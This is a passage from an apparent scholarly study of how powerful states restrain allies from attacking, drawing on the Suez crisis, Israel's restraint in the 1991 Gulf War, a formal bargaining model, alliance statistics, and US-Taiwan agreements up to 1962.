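From 22 to 24 October, British, French and Israeli representatives met in secret at Sèvres, outside Paris. They agreed that Israel would invade the Sinai peninsula. Britain and France would then demand that both armies pull back from the canal, and would land troops when Egypt refused. American officials saw Israel mobilising but thought it would probably attack Jordan. Eisenhower appealed to the Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, to hold back. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October, and the British and French ultimatum followed the next day. Bass describes the Eisenhower administration as shocked and enraged by the collusion.

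Deception explains well why no American threat reached London in the last week of October, but it explains the previous three months less well. Washington had known since August that Britain and France were assembling an invasion force, and it could have said then what it would do to the British economy. Macmillan knew a great deal about American views and still misjudged what Eisenhower would do. The dissertation's emphasis on communication fits those months better than the book's emphasis on deceit.

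Once the fighting started, the United States used its power. It voted against its allies at the United Nations and withheld its help while Britain's finances deteriorated. To keep the pound at its fixed rate of $2.80 as holders sold it, the Bank of England had to buy pounds with its gold and dollar reserves, which fell by roughly $280 million in November. Britain needed to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, where American support was decisive. The US Treasury made clear that it would not give that support while the British remained in Egypt.

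Eisenhower also used oil to apply pressure. Egypt had sunk ships to block the canal, and saboteurs in Syria had wrecked pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq, so Western Europe needed oil from the Americas. Eisenhower held back the emergency plan for supplying it.

Eden's government accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, when its troops held only part of the canal. It announced a full withdrawal on 3 December. A week later the IMF approved about $1.3 billion for Britain, which drew some $560 million immediately. The last British and French troops left before Christmas. Israel stayed in parts of Egypt until March 1957, when it withdrew under threat of sanctions and with American assurances about the Straits of Tiran, which it would recall ten years later.

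The Suez crisis is unusually good evidence for Pressman's theory because the United States first failed to prevent an invasion and then succeeded in ending it. The countries and leaders were the same in October and November, and the United States was no stronger. The main change was that it began to use its power.

However, Britain's position had also worsened by November. The invasion had caused the run on the pound and the oil shortage, which gave the United States more leverage than it would have had in August. The Soviet Union had threatened Britain and France with rockets on 5 November, and the invasion had divided the British public. An earlier American threat might well have worked, but the case doesn't prove that it would have.

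The Suez invasion was also reversible, because Britain could withdraw its troops from Port Said. A patron that learns of an air raid after the bombs have fallen can punish the client but can't restore the target.

Commentators disagree about whether the pressure helped or hurt Washington. Greco and Zunes (2006), in *Reasons to Like Ike*, argue that it won the United States respect around the world. Brookings' opinion piece *Hagel's misreading of how to treat an ally* blames it for trends that led to the 1958 revolution in Iraq and for British and French refusals to help in Vietnam. It is hard to attribute such large effects to one decision, since Iraq's monarchy had domestic enemies and Britain and France had their own reasons to avoid Vietnam. But even the possibility of such harm can deter a patron, which may be why so many stop at persuasion.

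### The Gulf War, 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, President George H. W. Bush assembled a coalition that included several Arab states. Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, had a strong motive to attack Israel, because Israeli retaliation might make the Arab members leave. Iraq fired 39 Scud missiles at Israel during the war, and Israel never struck back. *Israel and the Conflict* (Shlaim 1994) gives the fullest account of how this happened, and relies heavily on a fifty-page report that the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* published a month after the war.

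Israel wanted the Iraqi military threat removed, as well as safety from missiles. Its intelligence officers estimated that Saddam could have nuclear weapons within a few years if he stayed in power, and its ministers dreaded a settlement that got Iraq out of Kuwait with its army intact. When Bush offered talks at the end of November, Foreign Minister David Levy reminded the American ambassador that Israel had kept a low profile because it understood that the United States would remove the threat. Levy also hinted that Israel might act alone if the United States did not. Israel thus had a preventive motive of the kind discussed earlier, and the American war addressed it by substituting for an Israeli attack.

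The Americans had begun asking Israel for restraint months before the war. In September Israel's defence minister, Moshe Arens, flew to Washington to ask for more aid and joint planning. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney turned down most of this, and the Americans explicitly asked Israel neither to pre-empt an Iraqi attack nor to respond to one. By late December the two governments had agreed that Israel would consult fully before taking military action. In return, Israel received intelligence that the Americans did not normally share and a secure line between the Pentagon and the Israeli defence ministry, called Hammer Rick.

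On 11 January 1991 Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official known to be sympathetic to Israel, arrived to ask for a promise not to retaliate. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir had already promised not to strike the Iraqi launch sites first. He would not give up the right to respond, but said that Israel would try to stay out of the war. Three days later Eagleburger told the Israeli general staff that American aircraft could destroy all the launchers in two days. He offered two batteries of Patriot anti-missile missiles with American crews if Israel promised not to respond to an attack. The Israelis declined, since they did not want foreigners to be responsible for their defence. (An aide to Arens denied at the time, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times (1991), that there had been any discussion of stationing the batteries before the war.)

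The first Scuds landed in Tel Aviv and Haifa early on 18 January. Arens now asked for the Patriots, and Cheney agreed immediately. Israeli experts did not think highly of them, but the public wanted them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rushes Defenses to Israel* (1991) reported that two batteries and their crews left the next day. A few days later, the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted the Israeli columnist Pinhas Inbari as saying that Israel would have to coordinate every action with Washington because American soldiers were there.

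The United States also denied Israel the means to attack safely. Military aircraft identify themselves by answering a radio signal with a prearranged code, a system known as "identification friend or foe". Coalition aircraft might have fired on Israeli jets that flew over western Iraq without the current codes. The Washington Institute's *Easy on the Stick* (2003) explains that American commanders withheld the codes and did not set aside any Iraqi airspace for Israel. Avihu Bin-Nun, who commanded the Israeli air force, later said that this was why it carried out none of its planned operations. James Baker, the American secretary of state, thought the Israelis would have struck back "sooner or later" if they had been given the codes.

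Baker, the patron's chief diplomat, and Bin-Nun, the client's air commander, agreed unusually closely about why the attack did not happen. However, Baker was taking credit for a success, and Bin-Nun was explaining why his force had done nothing. The Los Angeles Times' wartime report *Israel Lacked U.S. Codes to Protect Its Jets* complicates their story. In it, an American military official denied that the United States was using the codes as pressure, and said that commanders already had enough trouble coordinating the coalition's own aircraft. The report also described an understanding that the Americans would clear an air corridor if a later missile attack did serious damage. Israel would first tell the American air attaché in Tel Aviv what it intended to do, and the attaché would inform the American command in Riyadh.

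It is hard to tell how firm that understanding was. Nobody had defined what counted as serious damage or who would decide. Bin-Nun recalled being led to believe that the Americans would not clear the area. Shlaim cites a version released in Washington after the war, in which Arens asked without success for the codes after every attack, and later for a corridor over Saudi Arabia. A wartime chronology released by the Department of Defense (1996) cites a 1 February press report that Israeli pilots still lacked the codes. Even if the understanding was real, Washington would still have had warning of any raid and a last chance to object.

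The hardest test came after 22 January, when a Scud hit Ramat Gan, near Tel Aviv, killing three people and wounding 96. Sharon and other ministers wanted to retaliate. The chief of staff, Dan Shomron, and his deputy, Ehud Barak, advised against it. They argued that Saddam wanted to draw Israel into the war, and that destroying Iraq's military mattered more than hitting launchers and depended mainly on the Americans. Shlaim considers their advice decisive. American pressure influenced the officers, who accepted that Israeli aircraft could not operate freely over Iraq without American agreement, but they also thought restraint was in Israel's interest.

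Israel used its restraint to bargain for a greater American effort against the Scuds. Barak and a colleague went to Washington in late January and said that one well-aimed conventional warhead might force Israel to respond. Afterwards the coalition attacked the launchers more often, and fewer missiles fell on Israel. Bin-Nun later criticised the American hunt for the launchers. JTA's *U.S. and Israel denounce general who decried U.S. role in Gulf* reports the Pentagon's reply that it had flown far more raids than he credited. Analysts have since found little firm evidence that aircraft destroyed any mobile launchers, and have doubted how many Scuds the Patriots stopped. The raids and the Patriots seem to have worked better politically than militarily as substitutes for an Israeli attack. Shamir could cite them to defend his restraint, and polls showed that about 80 per cent of Israelis supported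 his policy.

Money helped less during the war than one might expect. The Washington Institute mentions American pledges of several hundred million dollars, but *The prospects of American pressure on Israel* describes how the United States initially refused to compensate Israel for its losses. Congress approved $650 million in March, after the fighting had ended. Cheney announced on 30 May that the United States would provide Israel with ten used F-15 fighters and continue to fund 75 per cent of the cost of its Arrow anti-missile programme, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, May 30, 1991*.

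Restraint may have been weaker by the end of the war than the outcome suggests. In mid-February Arens still wanted to strike, and Shomron had come to agree. Arens thought the coalition would survive an Israeli raid that late in the war, and that the Americans would have to get out of the way if he simply told them his aircraft were coming. The army had a plan ready. Then the last Scuds fell harmlessly in the desert, and Bush declared a ceasefire on 28 February.

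Mosaic's *Israel Agreed Not to Retaliate During the Persian Gulf War* (2018) reports that Arens later questioned whether the coalition had ever been as fragile as Washington claimed. Other Israelis thought that restraint had weakened Israel's ability to deter attacks, because Shamir had publicly promised to retaliate and then had not. Withholding something an ally needs for an attack also restrains it only until it can supply that thing itself. By 2003, when another war with Iraq was close, the Washington Institute warned that withholding the codes might not work again. Israel had better satellites and longer-range strike forces, and might go ahead despite the risk of a clash between friendly aircraft.

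### Testing the theory

Pressman's theory explains Suez and the Gulf War well, but ten episodes are not many to test a theory with four conditions. With that many possible causes of failure, a scholar can usually find one after the event. In 1982, for example, American leaders disagreed with each other and Israel also deceived them, so we can't tell from this case which of the two mattered. Every episode also involves the United States and either Britain or Israel.

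If the only evidence that a patron mobilized its power is that the client gave way, the theory is circular and can't be proved wrong. A fair test needs evidence of mobilization that does not depend on the result, such as a withheld code or a written threat to stop arms deliveries. Such evidence exists for the successes of 1977 and 1991. The success of 1973 is harder to classify, because Meir decided against a first strike by anticipating what Washington would do. Pressman's definition allows for this, but if a client's expectations count as the use of power, there is little difference between using power and merely having it.

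Some patrons that failed to restrain an ally did go beyond persuasion. Kennedy, for example, made serious threats over Dimona. Pressman can fairly reply that neither Kennedy nor his successors carried them out, but this shows that mobilization is a matter of degree. Someone has to judge how much is enough, preferably without knowing the outcome.

Another possible explanation is that Washington did better in 1973 and 1977 simply because Israel had come to depend on it more, which gave it more to withhold. France was Israel's main supplier of advanced aircraft until 1967, and the United States had taken over that role by 1973. The 1982 invasion of Lebanon counts against this explanation, because Israel depended heavily on the United States by then and invaded anyway. It is probably Pressman's best case against a theory based on power alone.

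Some of his conditions are also hard to check, because evidence of whether leaders agreed, or of what a client told its patron, often depends on the memories of people with reputations to protect. In a study of American diplomacy with partners at war, Brookings (2026) asked officials the same questions about four conflicts and sometimes heard differing accounts of the same high-level meeting. The dispute over what Haig told Sharon is a similar case.

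Larger datasets avoid the problem of small numbers but measure something different. In *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, Hwang (2025) used 792 records of individual states' behaviour in international crises between 1918 and 2016. He tested whether relatively weak states that had a defence pact with a major power were less likely to respond militarily, and found an additional restraining effect from having a major ally, mainly during the Cold War.

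This finding need not contradict Pressman, though it appears to favour the view that Pressman rejects, because it concerns whether a state had a powerful ally and not what that ally did. An average effect is compatible with many individual failures, and patrons in the Cold War may have used their power more often. Hwang suggests that they might also have had more power to use, partly because weak allies then received economic and political support as well as military protection. He counts only defence pacts as alliances, which leaves out the American tie with Israel.

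Kwoun proposes that restraint grows out of separate disagreements within an alliance, which gives a different account of when a patron will use its power. Besides the fear of a precedent, he considers what a crisis would show others. He especially wants to explain why a state would use formal tools of influence against an ally when it could stay neutral, decline to fight or just say that it disagrees. He compares the Suez and Iraq crises with others from the same periods to find out.

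Kwoun's argument mainly challenges Pressman's condition about the patron's highest security goals. Both accounts can explain American pressure at Suez. Bass reports that Eisenhower saw the invasion as gunboat diplomacy that might lose the West ground in the Cold War, and that concern could be either a high security goal or a worry about the example being set. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a crisis where the patron's security was at stake but there was no separate quarrel, or the reverse. If the patron pressed hard only when there was a separate quarrel, Kwoun would be right.

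Kwoun does not try to explain whether restraint succeeds once a patron attempts it, so his theory could replace one of Pressman's conditions without contradicting the others. But it would make patrons harder to predict, because a client planning an attack would have to consider how the attack would affect every other dispute with its patron, even those unrelated to the target.

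## When a promise of protection restrains and when it emboldens

A promise to defend a client is often the most valuable thing a patron can withhold, as Golda Meir's decision not to strike first in October 1973 suggests. But the same promise can embolden the client, as Germany's promise emboldened Austria in July 1914. Economists call a similar problem moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care.

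A patron wants some boldness from its client. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, draws on a model by Alastair Smith in which a promise of defence deters attacks by making the client more likely to fight back. Boldness becomes a problem for the patron when the client also grows bolder in quarrels that the patron would rather it settled, or starts quarrels of its own.

### A model of the client's choice

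Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, built a mathematical model of a dispute between a challenger, its target (the client) and the target's ally (the patron). The challenger moves first, demanding a share of something the client holds, such as territory. The patron then either offers to support resistance or advises the client to concede. The client moves last, and if it resists, there is a war.

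The model uses these quantities:

- x is the share that the challenger demands, from 0 to 1.
- p is the client's chance of winning a war alone, and q is its higher chance of winning with the patron's help.
- v_t, v_a and v_c are the values that the target, the ally and the challenger put on the whole of what is in dispute.
- c_t, c_a and c_c are their costs of fighting.
- k_t is what the target loses if it goes against its ally's advice and so damages the alliance.

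If the patron advises conceding, a client that resists will fight alone and damage the alliance as well. It will therefore concede any demand up to

x(1) = (1 − p) + (c_t + k_t)/v_t.

If the patron offers support, the client has a better chance of winning, and now it damages the alliance by giving in. It will concede only up to

x(2) = (1 − q) + (c_t − k_t)/v_t.

The patron also cares how much the client gives up, though it would have to pay its own share of a war. It prefers fighting alongside the client to seeing it concede more than

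x(3) = (1 − q) + c_a/v_a.

For any demand between x(2) and x(1), the client does what the patron advises. A more valuable alliance widens this range, because a larger k_t raises x(1) and lowers x(2). So the alliance makes the client more responsive to its patron, who can then hold it back or encourage it to resist.

Suppose all three players value the disputed good at 1, with p = 0.4, q = 0.7, c_t = 0.1, k_t = 0.2 and c_c = 0.1. Without an ally, the client would concede up to 0.7, which is its 0.6 chance of losing plus its 0.1 cost of fighting. With an ally, x(1) is 0.9 and x(2) is 0.2, so the outcome depends on the patron's cost of war.

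| Patron's cost of war (c_a) | Largest concession it prefers to war, x(3) | What the client concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

At a cost of 0.3, the patron would support the client against any demand above 0.6. The challenger knows this and demands exactly 0.6, because fighting both allies would give it only 0.2 (a 0.3 chance of winning minus a cost of 0.1). The client therefore concedes 0.6 instead of the 0.7 it would have conceded alone.

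At a cost of 0.8, the patron would rather see the client give up everything than fight. The challenger can then demand 0.9, and the client concedes it, which is 0.2 more than it would concede with no ally. That 0.2 is exactly what the client would lose by defying its patron, so the challenger in effect gains what the alliance is worth to the client. At a cost of 0.4, the client concedes the same amount with or without the alliance. Victor Cha argued that close ties give the patron control, and in this example that control makes the client concede more when its patron is reluctant to fight.

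Czechoslovakia was in roughly this position in September 1938. It had a treaty with France, but when Germany demanded its border regions, the British and French governments pressed it to give them up. They told President Edvard Beneš that if he refused and war followed, France would not join in. He gave way, and six months later Germany occupied Prague. The model has only a single demand, and conceding ends the dispute. But a real concession can leave the client weaker when the next demand comes, and a client that expects this has more reason to ignore its patron's advice.

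### When the players misjudge each other

Nobody fights in these examples, because the challenger knows how much it can demand. War becomes possible when it has to guess. Suppose it can't tell whether the patron's cost of war is 0.3 or 0.8. It can demand 0.6 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.9 and risk a war against both allies. The larger demand is the better bet if the challenger puts the chance that the patron is reluctant, with a cost of 0.8, above about 57 per cent.

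If that bet fails, the patron ends up in a war that the challenger would have avoided if it had been better informed. This is at most mild entrapment, since the patron would rather fight than see the client give up 0.9.

A client can also end up abandoned because the challenger overestimates how much the client values the alliance. Suppose everyone knows that the patron's cost is 0.8, but the challenger doesn't realize that the client would lose only 0.05 by defying the patron. The client will concede no more than 0.75, but the challenger may still demand 0.9. The patron then advises the client to accept, and the client refuses and fights alone.

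The client could not drag its patron into that war, at least with these payoffs. A client fights alone only if it expects to keep more that way than by conceding. The patron also wants the client to keep as much as possible, and it suffers no losses from the fighting if it stays out, so it too prefers the client fighting alone to the concession. If it also preferred the concession to a joint war, it will stay out. Here staying out is worth 0.4 to the patron and joining is worth −0.1.

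Entrapment in the full sense requires a patron that loses something by standing aside, and in this example the loss would have to exceed 0.5. The loss might be damage to the patron's reputation, or the danger that the rival would attack the patron's own troops next. A client that knows its patron would suffer such a loss can ignore the advice to concede, because the patron will help anyway. Much of the argument about real alliances is over how large that loss is.

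### What the records of disputes show

Fang and colleagues also report that a statistical test they ran supports their main finding that an ally's advice to settle can persuade a state to give way if that state values the alliance highly.

However, the data do not record what the ally advised. Some allies in the sample may have urged resistance or said nothing. Researchers also have to estimate how much a state needs its ally, usually from the ally's share of the two states' combined capabilities. A weak state will score high on this measure with almost any ally, and it may concede simply because it expects to lose.

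The pattern was different in another set of confrontations, from 1920 to 2014. In years when the challenged state kept the same leader, states with more important allies resisted more, as the emboldenment argument would predict, but in years when the leader changed, they resisted less. One explanation is that new leaders want to look strong, but those who depend heavily on an ally can't risk losing its support while their position at home is insecure.

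The finding about new leaders is fragile. In an older and more widely used dataset, the difference between the two kinds of year is no longer statistically clear after controlling for other influences. The records also count any change of leader in the year of the dispute, so they may include changes that came after the dispute or because of it. The link between important allies and greater resistance does hold in the older dataset, but it is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' result. The conflict may arise partly because neither analysis has data on what patrons told their clients.

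Leaders who had taken power by force, as Park Chung Hee had in 1961, also resisted more often in the 1920–2014 data, though that pattern disappears if resistance includes threats as well as actual force. Kim's *The Supply Side of Security* (2016) treats alliances as contracts and argues that a state's bargaining power depends partly on whether its leader favours the alliance, whether that leader is vulnerable, and how strong the domestic opposition to the alliance is. The same threat from a patron might therefore work on one leader but not on the next.

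In a 2025 test, Hwang found extra restraint from a major ally mainly during the Cold War, which is another reason to doubt that a promise of protection has one constant effect. An average over many decades may combine patrons that urged caution with patrons that wanted a fight.

### Promises that cover a client's own attack

The terms of a treaty also matter. Benson sorted 319 alliance commitments from 1816 to 2000 by their purpose and by what would oblige an ally to help. A promise is deterrent if it is meant to preserve the status quo and compellent if it is meant to force a rival to change it. He then compared states that held each kind of promise with states that had no alliance.

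| Kind of promise | Number | When the ally must help | Relationship with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional compellent | 33 | In any war, including one that its partner starts | The partner is 249% more likely to start a dispute |
| Conditional compellent | 19 | If a rival refuses a stated demand | No discernible relationship |
| Unconditional deterrent | 64 | If a rival seems threatening, even before it attacks | Violent attacks on the partner can increase |
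| Conditional deterrent | 139 | If a rival attacks first | A rival is 18% less likely to start a dispute |
| Probabilistic deterrent | 64 | Possibly, since the treaty leaves the ally some discretion | No deterrent effect on violent conflict |

States with an unconditional promise started disputes about three and a half times as often as states without an ally. This 249 per cent increase is the clearest statistical sign of emboldenment. Germany and Italy made such a promise in the Pact of Steel, signed in May 1939, which required each to support the other with all its forces in any war, whoever began it.

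The promise does not fully explain those disputes. Benson expects states to sign such treaties when they already both want to change the status quo. Germany, for example, was planning to attack Poland before it signed the Pact of Steel. A cautious patron would be unlikely to make such a promise to a client that worried it, so the figure comes mostly from alliances between willing partners.

A few treaties can also dominate results of this kind. Earlier researchers had classed every promise to use force without first being attacked as "offensive". Benson looked at the conflicts started before 1945 by states that held such a promise against their target, and found that three agreements accounted for 60 per cent of them. One was the Pact of Steel. Another was an 1832 agreement in which Britain and France threatened to use force unless the Netherlands withdrew its troops from Belgium. The Dutch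 could have avoided force by leaving, and the promise would then have had no further use.

The 18 per cent figure concerns how often rivals start disputes with a protected state. A patron with a client like Rhee would find it more useful to know whether an ordinary defensive promise makes the protected state itself more aggressive, but Benson's headline results don't show this.

Benson's category of unconditional deterrent promises is the most relevant to pre-emptive attacks. In August 1939 Britain promised to help Poland if Germany took any action that clearly threatened Polish independence and that Poland considered it vital to resist with force. The promise was defensive, but it left much of the decision about when to fight to the Polish government. Benson suggests two reasons why such promises may be associated with more violence. States may make them only when war is already close, in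 which case the danger caused the promise. Or a rival that expects a first strike may attack before it comes.

A patron can write its promise more narrowly. The Triple Alliance of 1882 obliged Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy to help one another only against an unprovoked attack, and each ally could judge for itself whether its partner had provoked the war. American treaties often commit each party to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which leaves room for Congress to refuse. Both are of Benson's probabilistic type. They give the patron a way out, but Benson finds no sign that such promises deter violent attacks, so a patron that keeps control over its client this way may be protecting it less.

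### How often patrons get drawn in

If promises regularly emboldened clients, we might expect patrons to be drawn into many wars. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, looked for American examples from 1948 onwards and found very few. He counted cases of entanglement, where an alliance draws a state into a conflict in any way, for example through concern for its reputation. This is broader than entrapment, where the ally's aggressive behaviour draws the state in.

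Lind's (2016) review of Beckley's research, *Article Review 52*, reports that the United States took part in 188 disputes involving at least a threat or display of force between 1948 and 2010. Beckley saw some evidence of entanglement in 18 of them, which belonged to five larger conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these he thought the evidence was mixed, since the United States had other reasons to act and limited what it did for its allies. He also found four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States broke a commitment or held an ally back.

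Lind objects that Beckley examined the 18 disputes closely but not the other 170. Her example is the Korean War, which is not on his list even though American officials argued in 1950 that failing to defend South Korea would make it harder to maintain alliances in Europe. During the Cuban missile crisis, officials worried that inaction would damage their credibility over Berlin. She also points out that the five conflicts, though few, include Vietnam.

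Their disagreement is largely about what to call this concern for credibility. Beckley blames American leaders for defining their country's interests too broadly, and notes that most of the allies they wanted to reassure did not want them to fight in Vietnam. Lind replies that leaders saw Vietnam as a vital interest partly because they had alliances to preserve, and that this is what entanglement means. She seems to be right about the definition. But in her examples, fear for their reputation drew American leaders in, so the examples are poor evidence that clients often trap their patrons.

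Kim reached a similar conclusion in a 2011 article, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*. As Peh and colleagues summarise his view, strong states can usually prevent entrapment or refuse to go along with it, and they seem preoccupied with it mainly because they fear abandonment so little. Weak states are more exposed to entrapment. In the late 1950s Japan worried that the American bases it hosted would bring it into a war with China or the Soviet Union, yet its treaty gave it little say over what the Americans did.

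However, a patron can stay out of a client's war and still fail to prevent it. When Israel attacked Egypt in 1967, the United States did not join the fighting, so the war would not count as American entanglement, but it was still a failure of restraint. Beckley's sample contains only conflicts in which the United States took part, so it can't show how often American clients fought wars without it. Lind makes this point in Beckley's favour, because each war that Washington avoided would support Beckley's claim that patrons keep their freedom of action. But the same wars would also be evidence that a patron's freedom of action doesn't protect the client's target.

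### A client that wants to attack first

In Fang and colleagues' model, the client is responding to a demand. Park in 1968 and Rhee in 1953 wanted to use force themselves, and nobody was offering them a settlement to accept or refuse. The model does not cover a client's choice between attacking preventively now and facing a stronger rival later. The researchers' data have the same limit, since they describe how states respond when challenged.

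Some of the reasoning still applies. A patron's threat to withhold help will matter more if the help would greatly improve the client's chances, as in a long land war, and if the client has much to lose from damaging the alliance. In a single air raid, the patron's help may make almost no difference to the client's chances during the raid itself. The client is more likely to need its patron afterwards, when the rival retaliates.

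This makes it harder to restrain a client with a defensive promise. A treaty may exclude wars that the client starts, but retaliation is also an attack on the client, and it may be much larger than the raid that provoked it. The patron might then decide that it can't let the client lose. If the client expects that, it has protection in practice, whatever the treaty's terms. Narrow wording works best when the patron would suffer little from standing aside. It is least effective when the patron has troops in the client's territory or has said publicly that its reputation depends on the client's survival. Lind's examples suggest that American leaders have often felt bound in this way.

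A patron might instead offer a stronger promise, so that the client feels safe enough not to strike. This could alarm the rival and give it a reason to attack before the new alliance takes effect. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, surveyed wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence that states had started any of them to forestall a new alliance. They argue that the allies can often buy off the rival with concessions, or limit how much and how quickly the alliance will add to their strength. In 1990, for example, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for large loans and limits on NATO troops in the east. When an alliance would take effect very quickly, the rival has a strong motive to attack but may not have time.

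The stronger promise might also embolden the client it was meant to reassure, and the statistical evidence is too coarse to show how often that happens. The Americans who dealt with Rhee evidently did not rely on a treaty's wording to prevent it. They kept the Everready plan after signing their treaty with South Korea, presumably because American troops there would have had little chance of staying out of a war he started.

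## A written veto: Taiwan's plans against mainland China

The United States relied more on a written promise with Taiwan than with South Korea, because an American general commanded South Korea's army but not Taiwan's. In 1953 Taiwan's government promised to consult Washington before any major attack on mainland China, and by the end of 1954 it had promised in writing not to use force without American agreement. Vance got less from Park in 1968, when Park promised only to consult.

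Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, formally the Republic of China, fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communists. It still claimed to be the government of all China. It also held several small islands within artillery range of the mainland, including Quemoy, which gave either side an easy way to start a fight.

### From a secret promise to an exchange of notes

In June 1950 President Truman ordered the US Seventh Fleet to keep either side from attacking the other across the Taiwan Strait. Eisenhower changed the order in February 1953 so that the fleet no longer shielded the mainland from Chiang. The Nationalists promised that same year to consult before major offensives, according to the chapter headings of the State Department's *The China Area*, a collection of American diplomatic records.

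By November 1954 the two governments were negotiating a defence treaty, and both now described the promise as one not to attack without American consent. McConaughy (1954), in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Office of Chinese Affairs*, recorded an argument over what to do with the promise. Walter Robertson of the State Department wanted to put it into a protocol to the treaty. He worried that if Chiang's forces struck the mainland and the Communists hit back at Taiwan, the treaty might oblige the United States to fight a war that Chiang had started.

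The existing promise did not satisfy Robertson. It was vague, and only military officers had made it. A later government in Taipei might drop it, and he did not think the Senate would accept it as binding.

George Yeh, the Nationalist foreign minister, replied that the promise was absolutely firm. When the Communists shelled Quemoy on 3 September, he said, his government had waited eight or nine hours before firing back so that it could get American agreement. Yeh had reason to make his government look obedient, but he was talking to officials who could check, and Robertson did not dispute his account. If the story is right, the promise already restrained Chiang in matters much smaller than a major offensive.

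Yeh objected to publishing the protocol, not to its substance. The hope of returning to the mainland sustained the people on Taiwan, and he did not want to publicly renounce even a nominal right to return. A protocol would also have to go before Taiwan's legislature. Wellington Koo, the ambassador in Washington, warned against letting the world see "a U.S. leash around the neck of Free China".

Koo also complained that the restriction applied to only one side. Taipei would have no say in an American attack launched from Okinawa, even though China could retaliate against Taiwan. Robertson answered that Taipei would have a veto over American forces based on Taiwan. Koo pointed out that any host government has that right, with or without a treaty. He wanted at least a nominal say over the American islands, but Robertson refused.

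They settled on an exchange of notes between the two foreign ministers, which is what Yeh had asked for. Dulles (1954), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, sent his ambassador the wording that both sides had accepted on 19 November. It had three operative parts:

- Any use of force by either party, from Taiwan or from other territory that the Nationalists held, would be "a matter of joint agreement".
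- Neither party needed agreement for emergency action that was "clearly" self-defence.
- Forces that the two countries had built up together would not leave Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, without mutual agreement, to a degree that would "substantially diminish" the islands' defences.

The first part covers any use of force, even a small raid, whereas the 1953 promise left room to argue about whether an operation was major. The wording also covers American forces operating from Taiwan, but not those on Okinawa, so this reciprocity gave Koo little more than the appearance of equality that he wanted for the legislature. Taipei did gain recognition of its right to defend any territory it might control in future, which kept alive the idea of a return to the mainland.

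The self-defence exception allows a client to return fire. It could hardly cover a preventive attack, but a pre-emptive one is a harder case, because a government that believes an assault is hours away can call its own strike an emergency. The notes did not specify who would decide whether that government was right.

The last part dealt with the offshore islands. The two governments signed the treaty itself on 2 December. It covered attacks on Taiwan and the Pescadores, and extended to other territory only by mutual agreement (USC, *Mutual Defense Treaty*, 1954). If Chiang moved American-equipped divisions to Quemoy, he would weaken the territory Washington had promised to defend and make it harder for Washington to let Quemoy fall.

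Dulles (1954), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, told Eisenhower that the arrangement would "not enable the Chinese Nationalists to involve us in a war with Communist China". His summary made the note sound more restrictive than it was. He described a promise by the Nationalists alone and left out the exception for self-defence. He also said the Nationalists would not transfer military equipment to the offshore islands without American agreement, although the note restricted only transfers large enough to weaken Taiwan substantially.

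That difference mattered by 1958, when Chiang had put roughly a third of his army on the offshore islands against American advice. The notes gave Washington grounds to object, but whether Taiwan's defences had suffered "substantially" was a matter of judgement, and Washington never forced the issue.

The notes also didn't cancel American protection, or set any other penalty, if Chiang attacked without agreement. Either party could end the treaty, which gave Washington a real threat, but ending it took a year's notice. The treaty also had the usual American clause about constitutional processes, so Washington could do less than Chiang hoped. Even so, Robertson's problem of retaliation remained, because a president would have found it hard to punish an ally under attack.

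The notes were dated 10 December 1954, and Washington released them early in 1955, when the Senate took up the treaty. Dulles thought the wording was so even-handed that Taipei should welcome publicity. Publication addressed the Senate's worry about an accidental war. It also showed Beijing that an attack from Taiwan would need American approval, much as Bismarck's publication of the Dual Alliance had shown Russia where Germany stood. But Beijing could now hold Washington responsible for whatever Chiang did.

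### The communiqué of October 1958

On 23 August 1958 the Communists began a heavy bombardment of Quemoy. American warships escorted Nationalist supply convoys, and in October Dulles flew to Taipei. He and Chiang issued a joint communiqué in which the Nationalists renounced force as their means of returning to the mainland. The Harvard Crimson reported that they would rely on peaceful means for what they called their "sacred mission", and that Dulles had declared the United States would not "tolerate attacks against the Chinese Communists" in the strait.

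Four years earlier, Yeh had insisted that the Chinese people were not ready for such a public statement. Chiang accepted one after American escorts had kept his garrison supplied for two months. According to reports from Taipei, he also agreed to consider reducing that garrison if the Communists stopped firing.

But the communiqué did not completely rule out force. Its official English wording named the political principles of Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the republic, and not the use of force, as the "principal means" of success. Chiang's government later took "principal" to mean that it could still fight if mainlanders rose up against the Communists. By 1962 Chiang believed, or at least told the Americans, that an uprising was near.

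### Chiang's invasion plan of 1962

Famine had followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, and in the spring of 1962 tens of thousands of refugees crossed into Hong Kong. Chiang thought that landings and airdrops could turn hunger into revolt. A CIA report released in 2019 describes one version of Taipei's thinking. Nationalist forces would take a seaport, fortify it as a beachhead and connect it to Taiwan, then drop more troops behind enemy lines to spread a resistance movement. Later phases depended on holding the beachhead and on the resistance developing.

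The bargaining had begun with smaller operations. In 1961 Taipei proposed to drop teams of 200 to 300 men. Washington suggested teams of 20 instead, and Kennedy approved six of them. After months of preparation the Nationalists declined to go, saying such small teams would be useless.

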